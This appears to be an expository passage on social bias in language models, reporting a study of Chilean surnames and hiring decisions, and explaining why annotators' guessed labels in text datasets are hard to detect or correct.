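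The most recent test, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), examined social class by giving eight current models Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite. When forced to estimate status, Gemini 3.6 Flash rated a prestigious background 62 percentage points more probable for elite surnames than for common ones, but the surnames made practically no difference when it scored otherwise identical applicants. Five of the eight models met a strict standard for showing no meaningful effect of surname on their decisions. The correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models, the true correlation could be very different. Four models declined to infer status from any surname when given the option, so their associations appeared only in the forced estimates.

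The hiring decisions came with plenty of legitimate evidence about each applicant. A sentence that mentions a surgeon without any gender cue provides no evidence of the surgeon's gender, so a weak association may be enough to decide the answer. A model that shows no bias on an internal measure or in a hiring test therefore still has to be tested on ambiguous sentences.

### Why the guesses stay hidden

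Two projects could both store "Smith, the surgeon, arrived late" with the label "male", though one annotator might have read an earlier paragraph that calls Smith "he" and the other might have guessed. A program that has only the stored text and label must treat both cases the same way. Swapping, switching and balancing all work from the stored text and labels, and the corrections to output don't use the labels.

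A program can narrow the search by using the word list for gender swapping to find every sentence that contains no gendered word. A "male" label on such a sentence is suspect. But some of these labels came from context the dataset doesn't preserve, as with translations by subtitlers who had seen the film. The program also misses guesses in sentences where the only gendered word refers to somebody else. No such list exists for word senses, since almost any word can be a cue to the meaning of "pike".

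Comparing the labels with a good model's answers, as reviewers did for the standard word-sense test, would miss every guess that the model shares.

Identifying which labels were guesses would still not reveal the correct labels, because the text never contained that information. If the original documents survive, people can check a random sample of labels against them. This gives an estimate of how many labels in the whole dataset lack support, but it identifies the unsupported labels only within the sample.
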